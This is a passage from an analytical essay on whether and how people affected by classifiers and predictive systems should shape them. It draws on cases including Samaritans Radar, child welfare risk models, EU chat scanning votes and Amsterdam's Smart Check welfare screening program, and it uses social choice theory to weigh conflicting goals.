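On 29 October 2014, Samaritans, a charity that runs a British helpline for people in distress, launched Samaritans Radar, which was similar to the use that worried Mikal and colleagues' participants. Anyone on Twitter could sign up for the free program. It searched the tweets of people they followed for words and phrases suggesting that someone was struggling to cope, then emailed the tweet to the subscriber with advice on how to offer support. The charity wanted to give people a second chance to see a friend's tweet they had missed, but it didn't notify the people whose tweets it checked or ask for their consent.

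The first objections to Samaritans Radar came from people with experience of mental health problems, their friends and relatives, and mental health workers, according to TechRadar's *The Samaritans Radar debacle proved Twitter needs to better understand its users*. On launch day, a former Samaritans volunteer asked in a blog post, quoted by Responsible Data, what would happen if one of your followers was a stalker, since Radar would alert him when you were most vulnerable.

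In the petition *Shut down Samaritans Radar*, Short (2014) asked Twitter to cut off the program's access to tweets. A day after its launch, the program was already monitoring more than 900,000 accounts. Short warned that people would censor themselves or leave Twitter, and so lose friends who supported them there, and that some might stop trusting Samaritans enough to phone its helpline. One person who signed, quoted by Nonprofit Quarterly (2014), wrote that "people must have choice and control in how they seek help".

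Better accuracy wouldn't have answered these objections. If Radar had recognised distress perfectly, it would have been even more useful to a stalker.

Samaritans let people opt out, but Short objected that someone who had never heard of Radar couldn't opt out of it, and someone who did opt out would have to let the charity keep a record of who they were. In the petition, he rejected the existing program and said he would accept only a version that monitored people who had explicitly asked to join.

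The charity suspended Radar on 7 November, nine days after launching it, and apologised a week later. It said it had learned that it "must consult even more widely", so it had evidently consulted some people beforehand. It opened an online survey and planned events to gather more views. Civil Society's *Samaritans closes Twitter monitoring app permanently* (2015) reports that the charity also took legal advice. It closed Radar for good in March 2015 and deleted the data.

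The petition had 1,253 supporters, a tiny number compared with the accounts Radar monitored, and people could sign it whether or not Radar was monitoring them. Most of the people it monitored probably never knew. Some might have welcomed a message from a friend, and several of Mikal and colleagues' participants thought that identifying individuals could help them get care. The petition is good evidence of why people objected, but not of how many monitored people shared their objections.

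### Replying to abuse

Counterspeech systems write replies to hateful posts. They don't classify people, though a person or a program has to decide which posts need a reply. *Can NLP Tackle Hate Speech in the Real World?* (Dinkar, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 74 papers on counterspeech and identified a form of participatory design in only ten. In 26 papers, the researchers or other academics labelled or judged the replies. Nearly half the papers reused existing datasets, often ones that earlier researchers had built with help from charity workers.

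Dinkar and colleagues then held focus groups with five British organisations that work on online gender-based violence. Four campaign for or support women, so their staff were partly speaking for others. The participants from the fifth, a small rural charity, were young activists who had survived such violence themselves.

The researchers showed each group real abusive posts, mostly from Twitter, and asked how best to respond. Before choosing a reply, participants wanted to know when the post had appeared, how many people had seen it, how many followers its author had and how well he knew the woman he was attacking. The timing mattered because a reply to an old post can draw new attention to it. Participants from two organisations preferred sarcasm for someone with a large following, but would ask a young man with few followers something gentler, such as how he would feel if the target were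 his sister.

Two other organisations said that in small communities and ethnic minority groups, the abuser often knows the woman and spreads lies or private pictures to isolate her. This kind of abuse needs a different response from a dogpile, in which many people attack one person at the same time.

These requests would change the information and categories a system uses. The datasets mostly contain the words of the abusive post and little about its circumstances, and about 43% of the papers didn't mention which group the hatred was aimed at. To satisfy the organisations, a builder would have to collect more information about everyone involved. Some targets might object to that, especially if it meant revealing how they knew their abuser.

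One organisation wanted a single reply to shut down the abuser, support the target and educate bystanders. But some charities have strict rules against engaging with abusers at all.

The young survivors all wanted any machine-written reply to be identified as one. They also agreed that the program shouldn't have a female persona, because abusers would take it less seriously. Some thought a male persona would be more persuasive, while others wanted the program to have no gender.

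None of this shows that the organisations wanted automated counterspeech. The researchers explained the technology at the start and then asked about the best replies, which gave the organisations little opportunity to say they didn't want it.

### Adults whom a chatbot takes for teenagers

In January 2026, OpenAI began predicting which ChatGPT accounts belonged to people under 18, to give them extra protections. YouTube already had a similar system, which had wrongly classified countless adults as minors, according to Android Authority's *ChatGPT is rolling out YouTube-style age prediction* (2026).

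An adult whom ChatGPT mistakes for a teenager can correct the error through an outside company, Persona, which may ask for an official ID or a selfie. According to TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring*, many users minded the inconvenience less than being misread by a chatbot and having to give away more personal details to prove it wrong.

People who don't want OpenAI to predict their age can instead verify it by giving Persona an ID or selfie, where that option is available. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* states that Persona deletes the ID or selfie within seven days and that OpenAI never receives either. Avoiding the classifier therefore means giving the kind of information that some users didn't want to give. Short had made a similar complaint about Radar's opt-out.

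This evidence consists of complaints that a news outlet reported without saying how many people made them. Nobody had asked a cross-section of users what they wanted.

In *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts*, Fowler (2026) makes the opposite demand on teenagers' behalf. The article reports on tests by the Youth AI Safety Institute at Common Sense Media, an American non-profit that advises families about media. In August 2026 OpenAI introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers that was supposed to alert parents if a child might be in serious danger. A tester posing as a 13-year-old spent 15 minutes writing about harming herself on an account linked to a parent, but the parent received no alert. Longer conversations, some lasting an hour, didn't trigger one either. Fowler wants OpenAI to restrict ChatGPT to adults until it fixes such failures.

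Radar's critics objected to a program that told others about someone's distress. Fowler's objection that a program failed to do this is compatible with theirs, because a parent responsible for a child is very different from an unknown follower. But although the tests show what the system missed, they don't show what teenagers want, because the testers were only pretending to be teenagers. A girl who is afraid of her parents might feel about these alerts much as adults on Twitter felt about Radar's.

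### Families and child welfare agencies

Fuller evidence comes from American child welfare, where predictive tools mostly use administrative records instead of language. Agencies investigate reports of abuse and neglect and can take children from their parents. Some use a predictive risk model, which estimates a family's risk from records such as earlier reports about it. Staff see the estimate when they decide, for example, whether to investigate. As with text classifiers, builders must choose a target, the data and an action.

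For *Toward Algorithmic Accountability in Public Services* (2019), Brown, Chouldechova and colleagues held workshops with 83 people, including families involved with the child welfare system, agency employees and service providers. Participants were uncomfortable with algorithmic decisions, in large part because they distrusted the existing system. Brown and colleagues suggested that agencies could reduce this discomfort by being more open and communicating better.

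In the talk *Affected Community Perspectives on Algorithmic Decision-Making in Child Welfare Services* (Chouldechova, 2020), one of the co-authors described participants' reactions to a particular case. Participants approved of offering young mothers support such as home visits. But they saw it as a threat to tell a mother that women like her had a 1 in 5 chance of losing their child, and a 4 in 5 chance seemed a bigger threat. They wholly opposed any mention of a statistical tool in this situation.

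An agency could respond by offering the visit without mentioning the tool. That might make the mother more comfortable, but the agency would be less open. It would be safer to find out first whether people objected to the wording or to the tool.

Stapleton, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Imagining new futures beyond predictive systems in child welfare*, asked whether agencies should use predictive models at all. They held seven online workshops with 35 people. Most were parents whom an agency had investigated or people who worked in child welfare, and some were both. Each workshop began with a ten-minute explanation of how the models work. Participants then spent an hour discussing the models and an ideal child protection system, and finally wrote down at least four ideas for changing the models or the system.

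Of the 32 people who answered a survey question on whether predictive tools would lead to better outcomes, 19 disagreed, 5 agreed and 8 were neutral. Their suggestions covered all four kinds of request.

| Kind of request | What participants suggested |
|---|---|
| Change the classifier | Leave out demographics and zip codes; add data about caseworkers, services and the people who report families; look for families' strengths |
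| Change its surroundings | Set strict rules for using data; test the tools regularly, especially for racial bias; give families more control; never let software decide alone |
| Build a different tool | Evaluate the agency and its staff; advise people when not to report a family; direct help to families; help parents disprove an agency's claims |
| Use no predictive tool | Train and pay caseworkers better; change the law; give the money to families; abolish the child welfare system |

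Some of these ideas would use the classifier to assess the agency instead of families. A participant with 31 years' experience in the system said that if a family had had six cases, the agency had failed to help it six times. In her view, the records measured the agency and revealed nothing about the parents. Someone building a classifier for the agency would probably treat the same six cases as a sign of risk.

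Ten participants asked for models that don't use demographics or zip codes. One mother said it was unfair to expect her to have a case just because many of her neighbours had. Stapleton and colleagues point out that some researchers recommend using demographic data to reduce disparities. An agency could leave demographics and zip codes out of the model and still test it for racial bias, as other participants wanted, by comparing its errors across racial groups.

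The request to keep humans in charge is hard to satisfy. Several workers feared being blamed if they disagreed with a score and a child then died, so they might follow the score even when they had the final say. Human judgement is also not always careful. Some participants suggested going back to the checklists that agencies used before predictive models, but one caseworker admitted that she overrode her checklist all the time to get a different response.

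Participants were divided about using models to direct help to families. Many wanted money, housing or childcare for struggling parents, but feared that help from an agency would bring more surveillance. After one woman called a domestic violence hotline, the agency investigated her and took her child. A prediction that she needed help would be frightening from an office that could remove her child again, though it might be welcome from a charity.

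Some participants saw benefits in the existing tools. One worker thought they could reduce individual caseworkers' biases while larger reforms took shape. Opinions about the tools didn't always match opinions about the system. At the end of one workshop, all four participants, who worked in the field, agreed that abolishing the child welfare system would be best, but two would have kept the tools. A parent in another workshop wanted to reform the system but get rid of the tools.

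### How much depends on the question

Chouldechova co-authored both child welfare studies, but they reached different conclusions. Brown and colleagues worked with an agency that was developing a model, and asked about scenarios related to particular design choices. Stapleton and colleagues worked independently and asked open questions. Participants in both studies distrusted the system, but Brown and colleagues recommended better communication, while Stapleton and colleagues recommended that agencies stop using predictive models. Surveys that let welfare claimants choose only between a public servant and an AI program couldn't have recorded most of the suggestions in the table above.

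Stapleton and colleagues acknowledge that independence from an agency has a drawback. Researchers who work with the agency have a better chance of influencing its tool, but the agency has often already decided to use one. Independent researchers can ask whether it should, but the agency has no reason to listen to their answer.

The workshops may also have changed what people thought. Participants answered the question about better outcomes before and after their workshop, and according to an appendix, 19 moved from neutral to disagreement. That is also the total number who disagreed, so they may all have disagreed only after attending. Stapleton and colleagues still describe the overall effect as small, because answers to the other repeated questions stayed the same and most participants said their views had barely changed.

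People may have formed an opinion because they had learned how the models work, or may have gone along with the others in the room. The facilitators tried not to judge anyone's answers. But they used the same shared document for all the workshops, so later participants could read earlier comments, and the seven groups weren't fully independent.

None of these studies used a random sample. Stapleton and colleagues recruited 13 people through an organisation that supports affected parents and trains them as advocates, and found the rest through professional contacts who forwarded the invitation. A mother grateful for an agency's help may have been less likely to hear about the study. Ford and colleagues advertised through mental health charities, and Mikal and colleagues recruited mainly on Reddit, whose users tend to be young and male. Ford and colleagues' survey was also open in March 2018,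 when the Cambridge Analytica scandal over Facebook data broke, which may have made people more worried about privacy.

Even a random sample of 157 people would have a margin of error of about 8 percentage points, so it couldn't rule out that a slim majority would consent to having their own posts analyzed. Consulting a small group is a better way to find problems than to estimate how many people have them. A single former volunteer pointed out what a stalker could do with Radar, and Samaritans could have checked whether she was right without a survey.

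Stapleton and colleagues excluded anyone under 18 and recruited few people who had grown up in foster care or adoptive families. A mother who wants the agency to leave her family alone may also be speaking for her child, but a child in danger at home might want the agency to step in.

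## What should happen when goals conflict, or people want no classifier?

No version of a child welfare agency's software would satisfy both a mother who wants to be left alone and a child who wants help. A vote among the people affected seems a fair way to settle such a conflict.

### Why a vote may not settle it

Suppose the forum's operators want to run its abuse filter on private messages as well as public posts. They could use a strict filter, a lenient one or none. Three equally large groups rank these options differently.

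| Group | First choice | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targets of abuse | Strict | Lenient | None |
| Wrongly flagged authors | Lenient | None | Strict |
| Objectors to scanning | None | Strict | Lenient |

The authors get some abuse too, so they want mild filtering, but they would rather have no filter than lose more messages to a stricter one. The objectors don't want software to read private messages at all. If it is going to read them anyway, they want it to stop as much abuse as possible, because a lenient filter reads just as many messages and protects fewer people.

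Targets and objectors prefer the strict filter to the lenient one, targets and authors prefer the lenient filter to no filter, and authors and objectors prefer no filter to the strict one. Whichever option the forum picks, two of the three groups would prefer the same alternative. Each group's ranking is consistent, but the majority's preferences form a cycle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* traces this paradox to the Marquis de Condorcet, who published it in 1785.

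Whoever organises the vote can exploit this by choosing the order of the comparisons. If members choose between the two filters first and then compare the winner with no filter, they end up with no filter. They get the strict filter if they first compare the lenient one with no filter, and the lenient filter if they first compare the strict one with no filter.

The Borda rule, which WeBuildAI used to combine people's rankings, gives all three options 3 points. Groups of different sizes would break the tie, but the winner would then depend on the method. Suppose 40% of members are targets, 35% are authors and 25% are objectors. Any two groups still make a majority, so the circle remains. For every 100 members, Borda gives the lenient filter 110 points, the strict one 105 and no filter 85. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) describes a method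 called ranked pairs, which drops the majority preference with the smallest margin. Here that is the 60% who prefer no filter to the strict one, so the strict filter wins.

The lenient filter's win under Borda also depends on "no filter" being an option. If the manager rules that option out, the strict filter wins by 65 to 35, even though nobody has changed their mind about the two filters. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no method of combining rankings of three or more options can meet five conditions that each seem reasonable. In practice, a group that wants to avoid dictators and vetoes has to let its choice between two options depend partly on how its members rank the other options.

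The forum could also draw lots. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) describes a "maximal lottery", which divides the chances among the options in a cycle according to the size of each majority. For this forum, it would give the strict filter a 50% chance, no filter 30% and the lenient filter 20%. This takes everyone's ranking into account, but it doesn't give a woman who gets threats because of the draw a reason to put up with them.

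### Looking at what people stand to lose

Rankings leave out how much people care, so an objector who finds scanning distasteful counts the same as a woman who fears for her safety. The economist Amartya Sen took Arrow's theorem to show that good social decisions need more information than rankings provide. For example, someone could interview each group and score the harm to a typical member from 0 to 10.

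| Option | Target | Author | Objector | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict filter | 1 | 7 | 2 | 10 |
| Lenient filter | 6 | 2 | 3 | 11 |
| No filter | 9 | 3 | 0 | 12 |

These scores fit the earlier rankings. Adding up the harm now favours the strict filter. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) discusses the best-known argument for adding, by the economist John Harsanyi. He proved that a decision maker who follows the standard rules of rational choice, and who prefers one option to another whenever everyone affected does, must rank options by a weighted sum of what they are worth to each person. But the theorem doesn't give the weights. If an objector's harm counted three times as much as anyone else's, having no filter would give the lowest total.

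A builder could instead give priority to the worst affected and choose the option whose largest harm is smallest. Here that is the lenient filter, whose worst score is 6, compared with 7 and 9 for the other options. This rule protects people whom choosing by total harm would sacrifice, in this case the authors, but it depends heavily on one score. If the forum promised never to close an account over a private message, the author's 7 might fall to 5, and the rule would choose the strict filter. The rule also ignores how many people bear the smaller harms.

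Rights work differently because they exclude some options whatever the totals are. If reading the messages of people who aren't suspected of anything violates their right to confidential communication, the forum can't use either filter. Courts can enforce such limits. *Applied and Filtered* (2026) notes that in 2020 a Dutch court ruled against SyRI, a government system for spotting possible welfare fraud, under the article of the European Convention on Human Rights that protects private life. Rights also have the advantage that a person can invoke them without majority support.

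Rights can conflict too, since the targets of abuse have a right to safety. Dreyer (2026) discusses a similar conflict over scanning for child abuse in *EU Extends Voluntary Chat Control*. He thinks protecting children doesn't automatically take precedence over confidentiality, and the law has to balance the two. He also thinks an intrusion is easier to justify the more narrowly it targets suspects. On this approach, rights rule out the broadest scanning but leave much undecided.

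The groups could also bargain. Switching between any two of the three options makes at least one group worse off, so a deal would need a fourth option, such as a filter that reads only the messages recipients report. The target would have to read a threat before reporting it, so her harm might be 5, while the author's and the objector's might each be 1. If the forum already uses the lenient filter, everyone gains from the change.

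But if the forum has no filter, the deal would raise the objector's harm from 0 to 1, and he could block it. If the forum has the strict filter, the deal would raise the target's harm from 1 to 5, and she could block it. So the outcome of bargaining depends on what happens if talks fail, which builders usually decide. The fourth option would also win a vote against each of the others, so the original circle arose partly because the list of options was short. A real forum may not have such an option, but it should look for one before it votes.

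### Letting an authority decide

If no compromise works, an accountable authority can decide. For a forum this might be the owner, though members can't vote the owner out. Elected bodies have a better claim to decide, but their procedures can affect the decision as much as their members' views do.

The European Union has faced a real version of the forum's choice. From 2021, a temporary law let companies scan private messages for child sexual abuse. It covered known images and videos. According to the introduction to Dreyer's statement, it also covered analysing text for signs that someone intends to abuse a child. In March 2026, members of the European Parliament voted 458 to 103 for a narrower version. According to the European Parliament's *Child sexual abuse online*, they wanted to limit scanning to material already known or that someone had flagged, and to people a judicial authority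 had identified as suspects.

National governments didn't agree to this. On 26 March members rejected the broader version by 311 to 228, so the law lapsed in April. The governments then sent the broader version back for another vote. On 9 July, members voted 314 to 276 to reject it, but it survived. The European Parliament's *Combating child sexual abuse online* (2026) explains that rejection at that stage needed 360 votes, an absolute majority of all members, so being absent had the same effect as voting against rejection. Parliament did exempt encrypted messages, and the law now runs until April 2028.

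Taken at face value, these votes rank narrow scanning first, no scanning second and broad scanning last. Europe got the broad version for unencrypted messages, even though the ranking contains no cycle. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups that opposes mass scanning, reports in *The “Chat Control 1.0” saga* (2026) that an amendment to ban scanning for grooming also failed, although it received 346 votes for and 254 against.

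Voters can punish their representatives for this, a power most forum members don't have over a manager. But accountability works less well when people have to understand a voting threshold to know who was responsible. Some affected people can't vote, including the children whom child protection organisations speak for. To Vima reports that these organisations were among those pressing for scanning.

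Negotiations over a permanent law continue. According to *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026), negotiators had provisionally excluded encrypted messages but by late November had not decided whether to limit scanning to specific targets and require a judge's approval. They are due to meet again on 8 December 2026.

### Goals that deserve no weight

All the groups on the forum want something reasonable. But suppose a man who sends threats wants to keep reaching a particular woman without the filter catching him. If his goal counted like any other, the forum would have to weaken the filter slightly to accommodate him.

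Goodin (2010) argues in *Laundering preferences* that some preferences are so perverse that they lose any right to respect. Otherwise, a theory that counts only how well people's wants are satisfied couldn't distinguish feeding a starving person from indulging his sadism.

Deciding which goals to exclude is harder. One rule would count only what people want for themselves and ignore what they want for others. Chang (2000), in *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare*, discusses these "external" preferences, which can be altruistic as well as antisocial. Ignoring them all would exclude the harasser's wish to frighten the woman, but also her father's wish for her to be safe. A narrower rule would exclude a goal only if achieving it means wronging someone.

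A stated goal may not reveal the reason behind it. "I don't want your software to find me" could come from a harasser, a critic of a dictatorship or a woman hiding from a violent ex-husband. The builder has to find out why the person doesn't want to be found.

But the builder is a poor judge of which goals are legitimate. Schnoebelen complained that builders already overlook people whose goals are inconvenient, and a manager who can exclude "illegitimate" goals could easily use the word for the goals of members who complain a lot. The law is a better guide in most countries, where threats are crimes. But where homosexuality is a crime, a builder who followed the law would ignore gay members' wish to talk to one another. A vote among the other members could be just as bad for an unpopular minority.

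Since no judge can be trusted completely, the procedure should make exclusion difficult. The forum could write its rule before it knows whom the rule will affect, exclude particular goals rather than people, and publish its reasons. Someone outside the company could hear appeals. The harasser could then attend a meeting and say what he liked, but the forum would not count his wish to send threats. Listening to him would take a few minutes, whereas shutting out an honest critic whom a manager has mistaken for a troll could mean missing a serious fault in the filter.

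The harasser should keep other claims even if he is guilty. He can still object when the filter blocks an ordinary message to his sister. He can ask for a human to check the evidence and for a punishment that fits what he did. He may also need the forum to find work, and that goal is still legitimate even though another of his goals isn't.

Respecting the claims of the guilty also matters for a practical reason, since nobody knows in advance who they are. In the earlier example of 1,000 commenters, most of the people flagged had done nothing wrong, so taking away every flagged person's right to reply would mostly silence innocent people.

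The same goes for welfare. Someone who hides income from a benefits office isn't entitled to get away with it, but she can reasonably expect investigators to distinguish fraud from a forgotten form and to look only at relevant records.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Some people don't want a classifier at all, even one that balances their goals against other people's. The best-documented example is the opposition to Smart Check, a program Amsterdam developed to screen welfare applications. Smart Check used administrative records rather than text, so it wasn't a language classifier, but the dispute would have been much the same if it had used applicants' letters.

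Caseworkers in Amsterdam pass suspicious welfare applications to investigators, who can ask for bank statements, summon applicants and sometimes visit their homes unannounced. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a republished MIT Technology Review article, reports that investigators find nothing wrong in more than half of these cases. In 2019, the city began designing a program called Smart Check to replace the caseworkers' first screening. It wanted to investigate fewer people, find errors in a larger share of those cases, and avoid bias. It projected savings of €2.4 million a year and thought the program could spare up to 125 people a year from debt collection.

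The officials had reason to be careful. The Dutch government had used an algorithm to help spot fraud in childcare benefits, and had falsely accused nearly 35,000 parents. Most of them were migrants or migrants' children. The government resigned over the scandal in 2021.

Smart Check was trained on 3,400 past investigations. It scored each application using 15 characteristics, such as the applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses. Applications that scored above 0.56 went to an investigator, and staff made the final decision. The city chose a type of model whose workings people can inspect.

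From late 2021, officials presented the plan to the Participation Council, an advisory body of up to 15 people that included benefit recipients and their advocates. "We distrusted it from the start," one member, Anke van der Vliet, told the reporters. In March 2022 the Council advised the city to stop. It said the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights, and that scoring everyone was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. It also objected to using characteristics such as year of birth, and to the lack of transparency and democratic control.

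The city removed age and other variables that might cause discrimination, and carried on. In its own account, on Openresearch.amsterdam, the city reports the demand to stop but concludes that citizen participation played "a crucial role" in development. Removing the year of birth answered one of the Council's complaints, but not the complaint that the city was scoring about 97 honest applicants in every 100 to find the other 3.

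The city tested its first model in May 2022, and the results were worrying. The newsroom Lighthouse Reports analysed data the city released and published these figures for the original model.

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those with nothing to investigate | 25.86% | 43.88% |
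| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.60% | 33.33% |

The first three measures suggest bias against non-Dutch applicants, and the last suggests bias against Dutch ones. This happens because about 60% of non-Dutch applicants in the data were labelled as worth investigating, compared with 47% of Dutch applicants. The labels came from caseworkers' judgements, which could themselves be biased. When groups differ in this way, narrowing the gap on one measure tends to widen it on another.

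The city chose the second measure, the share of each group's applicants who are wrongly flagged. It reasoned that a needless investigation harms the person investigated, so every group should bear an equal share of that burden. This is a sensible reading of what applicants want, but the Council stopped engaging before the first results came in.

To equalise the burden, the team reweighted the training data. Among past cases that had deserved investigation, it gave more weight to applicants with Western nationalities and less to those with non-Western ones. Among cases that hadn't, it did the reverse. On the test data, the two groups then had almost the same share of wrong flags. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, warned that this might still leave particular groups, such as women with a migration background, worse off.

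The city then tried the program on live applications, nearly 1,600 in all. Its account and that of Lighthouse Reports differ on what happened.

| | City's account | Lighthouse Reports |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot dates | April to August 2023 | June to August 2023 |
| Performance | Apparently better than the old method, with fewer false positives | More investigations, and hardly better at finding cases that deserved one |
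| Bias | Inconclusive | Reversed, with more wrong flags for women and Dutch nationals |

*Researchworthiness*, the program's entry in the Algorithm Register, a public list of government algorithms, gives a third set of dates, April to July. Lighthouse Reports published more detailed results, along with its data and code, but it had to rely on totals the city calculated, and the city couldn't reproduce all its earlier figures exactly. The newsroom also notes that the program had replaced caseworkers' screening during the pilot, so the city could no longer compare the two for bias.

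In late November 2023, Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, ended the project because the city couldn't be certain of preventing discrimination. The city council agreed on 17 April 2024. The city estimated the cost at about €500,000, plus €35,000 for a consulting firm. A 2025 Max Planck Society news page mistakenly says the city suspended the program "earlier this year".

### Should a refusal be binding?

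The Council had asked the city to stop 20 months before the alderman did. If its advice had been binding, nobody would have gone through the pilot.

The main argument for making a refusal binding is that applicants couldn't avoid the program, since someone who needs welfare can't apply to another city hall. The anthropologist Carole McGranahan, cited in *Interdependent Navigation and Pragmatic Disengagement* (2025), distinguishes resistance, in which a subordinate pushes back against a superior, from refusal, which claims a relationship between equals. An office that responds to a refusal by deleting a variable treats the people who refused as advisers on its own project rather than as equals.

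Some objections can't be met by improving the system. *The Fall of an Algorithm* (2024), a study of how organisations come to abandon algorithms, makes this point about critics who think a system shouldn't exist. If builders may always respond to these critics by adjusting the system, they never have to consider whether the critics are right.

Pandey and Saxena (2026), in *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb*, argue that this can happen even when officials mean well. They studied official and community documents about a child welfare tool in Allegheny County and police surveillance in Detroit and Oakland. In their view, agencies record participation as attendance figures, coded feedback and compliance reports, which leave no place for demands not to deploy a system. The Amsterdam case only partly supports this, since the city plainly states in its account that the Council wanted the project stopped.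 But the demand had little effect at the time except as feedback on variables.

A community can enforce its refusal if it controls something the builder needs. *The Right to AI* (2025) describes a Māori initiative in New Zealand that controls how others may use Māori language data. A company that wants to train a model on those data has to accept the community's terms or do without the data. The Participation Council had no such power, because the city already held applicants' records.

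One argument against making the refusal binding is that the 15 people who refused may not have spoken for the roughly 35,000 people in Amsterdam who were receiving welfare by the end of 2024. Dong and colleagues found claimants only slightly less keen on AI than other people, so some of Amsterdam's applicants might have preferred the program to a caseworker they distrusted.

In January 2024 the city council abolished the Participation Council. According to the municipality's published decision (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2024), an evaluation had found that the system wasn't working properly. The decision doesn't mention Smart Check. The finding gives some reason to doubt that the Council could speak for applicants, but it doesn't show that the Council's advice was wrong. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, thought the Council would never have approved because there was "too much emotion in that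 group". But people had good reason to be afraid after the childcare scandal, and their fear was evidence of how much an investigation can hurt.

Refusing a classifier can also harm people. Suppose caseworkers send 70 of every 1,000 applications to investigators, who find nothing wrong in 40. A program that flagged only 50, including the same 30 that did contain errors, would spare 20 people a needless investigation. If a council rejected the program, those 20 people would never know it could have spared them. Smart Check apparently wasn't such a program, but the city learned that by testing it.

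Much of that testing didn't require live applicants. In its first trial, the city ran the model on recent applications, and staff re-examined the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. A binding refusal could therefore rule out live use and still allow some testing, though this wouldn't satisfy people who object to any use of their data.

Without Smart Check, Amsterdam went back to screening by caseworkers. The city's own analysis had found that they were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, called the cancellation "a decision to go back to the analog process", which he said had its own biases. When the reporters raised this with van der Vliet, she replied that her group had always said the existing system was discriminatory. She and other advocates wanted the city to deal with the cost of living, the paperwork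 and officials' distrust of claimants. The city therefore had more to decide than how to select people to investigate, though those complaints don't make the caseworkers any fairer.

One group's refusal can also determine what happens to another. In Amsterdam, the people who risked a wrongful investigation were largely the same people the program was meant to spare, although taxpayers also had an interest in the savings. On the forum, the people who risk being wrongly flagged are different from the people the filter protects, so if they could veto every filter, they would be choosing how many threats other members receive. A veto makes much more sense when the decision mainly affects the person who holds it, as when a patient refuses an operation.

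Some rules give people more power than advice but less than a veto. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes voting rules that treat one option as the default and require a supermajority, such as two thirds, to depart from it. These rules favor the default, which a presumption can justify, as the presumption of innocence does in a jury trial. A city could likewise presume that it shouldn't score people who need its help to live. If those people's representatives refused a classifier, officials would have to stop work unless two thirds of the city council voted to continue, after publishing a reply to each objection.

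In Amsterdam, this would have brought the question to elected politicians in the spring of 2022. Instead, city council members first heard about the project in March 2023, when officials were about to start the pilot. One of them, Elisabeth IJmker, felt that officials were informing the council rather than consulting it. This kind of delaying power would be most useful where a classifier can deprive people of something essential that they can't get elsewhere. For a newspaper's comment filter, a duty to answer objections in public would probably be enough.

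Any such rule would have to specify what a refusal covers. Amnesty International (2023) wants the Dutch authorities to ban black-box algorithms, whose workings people can't follow, and the operational use of self-learning algorithms. A ban on black boxes alone would probably not have stopped Smart Check, because people could inspect its reasoning. But a ban on all algorithms would go further than many claimants might want. In October 2023, Gemeente Amsterdam (2023) said that giving up algorithms entirely was neither possible nor desirable, and mentioned using them to step in early when someone is heading for serious debt.

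De Zwart suggested a program that looks for people who are entitled to welfare but haven't applied. It might use many of the same records as Smart Check, and some people would still object to the city searching those records. The people it could help most might not be on a council of benefit recipients, because they don't receive any benefits.

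## Does consulting affected people change the systems that are built?

Amsterdam's Participation Council told the city to stop work on Smart Check, but officials removed some variables and carried on. If builders usually respond like this, asking people about their goals achieves much less than supporters of consultation hope. What people can change depends partly on which decisions builders leave open when they ask.

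### What participants get to decide

*The Participatory Turn in AI Design* surveyed 80 research papers whose writers said they had used participatory methods to design an AI system. It places participation on a scale with four levels. At the lowest, builders consult people about their preferences, for example by having them rank options. At the second, builders include people by letting them discuss the options, and at the third, they collaborate with people to create new ones. At the highest, participants own the project and decide both what the system will be and how the design process will work.

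The scale builds on the "ladder of citizen participation" that Sherry Arnstein published in 1969, during the disputes over American urban renewal. *The urban right to AI* (2026) points out that her ladder measures how much power people have, not how many attend.

Most of the 80 projects were near the bottom of the scale.

| What participants did | Projects (of 80) |
|---|---|
| Helped to shape the user interface | 80 |
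| Stated preferences or values, for example in interviews or surveys | 68 |
| Took part more than once | 18 |
| Helped to shape the system's scope and purpose | 8 |
| Gave input on the model, its features, what it optimised or its threshold | 8 |
| Took part from beginning to end | 3 |
| Could rule out using AI | 0 |

In a comment section, the interface includes the warning that a flagged commenter sees. So in a typical project, the man who greets his friends with a reclaimed slur could have suggested a politer warning but would have had no say over the threshold that triggers it. In 74 of the 80 projects, project leaders also chose most of the participants themselves.

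The zero in the last row may reflect how the survey selected papers. It included only papers that described the design of an AI system, and a team whose participants had talked it out of using AI would probably have had no such paper to publish. The survey therefore can't show how often consultation stops a project. But the selection doesn't explain why so few participants influenced the purpose or the model of the systems that teams did design.

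Interviews with 12 of the researchers suggest some reasons. Company teams had to meet targets set by senior management, and academics had to publish quickly and fit projects into a semester. They could often discuss with participants only how to use AI, not whether to use it. One interviewee doubted that companies would change their plans because of what participants wanted.

*Participatory AI* (2025) reports that another review, which used Arnstein's ladder, also found that most projects only inform or consult people.

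Research on hate speech detection involves affected people even less. Wong (2024), in *What is the social benefit of hate speech detection research?*, rated 48 detection systems from 2016 to 2020 against eight principles of responsible language processing. For the principle of accountability, Wong found no evidence, such as participatory design or an ethics board's approval, for 46 of the systems and only partial evidence for the other two. More systems, 39, fully met the principle of reliability, which concerns documenting a system well enough for others to test it. Only one team had created its system together with the groups targeted by the hatred.

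Wong used public documents, so a team that consulted people without mentioning it would have scored badly. The review also suggests that the research has had little practical influence. The most cited paper on hate speech had 2,861 citations in Google Scholar, but only two in a large database of policy documents. Wong suspects that neglect of ethics has discouraged policymakers and charities from using the research, though the review can't establish why they ignore it.

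*Voices in the Loop* (Mushkani, 2026) catalogued 131 participatory AI projects, including only those with a documented way for people to influence decisions. That rule would have excluded many of the 80 in the earlier survey, so the catalogue's more encouraging results are more useful for showing what people influence when they have some power than how often they have it. Communities led 39 of the projects, and only 6 were public consultations. People helped to define the problem in 85 projects and took part in governing the system in 72, but they seldom worked on the model itself, taking part in its development in 9 and its training in 16.

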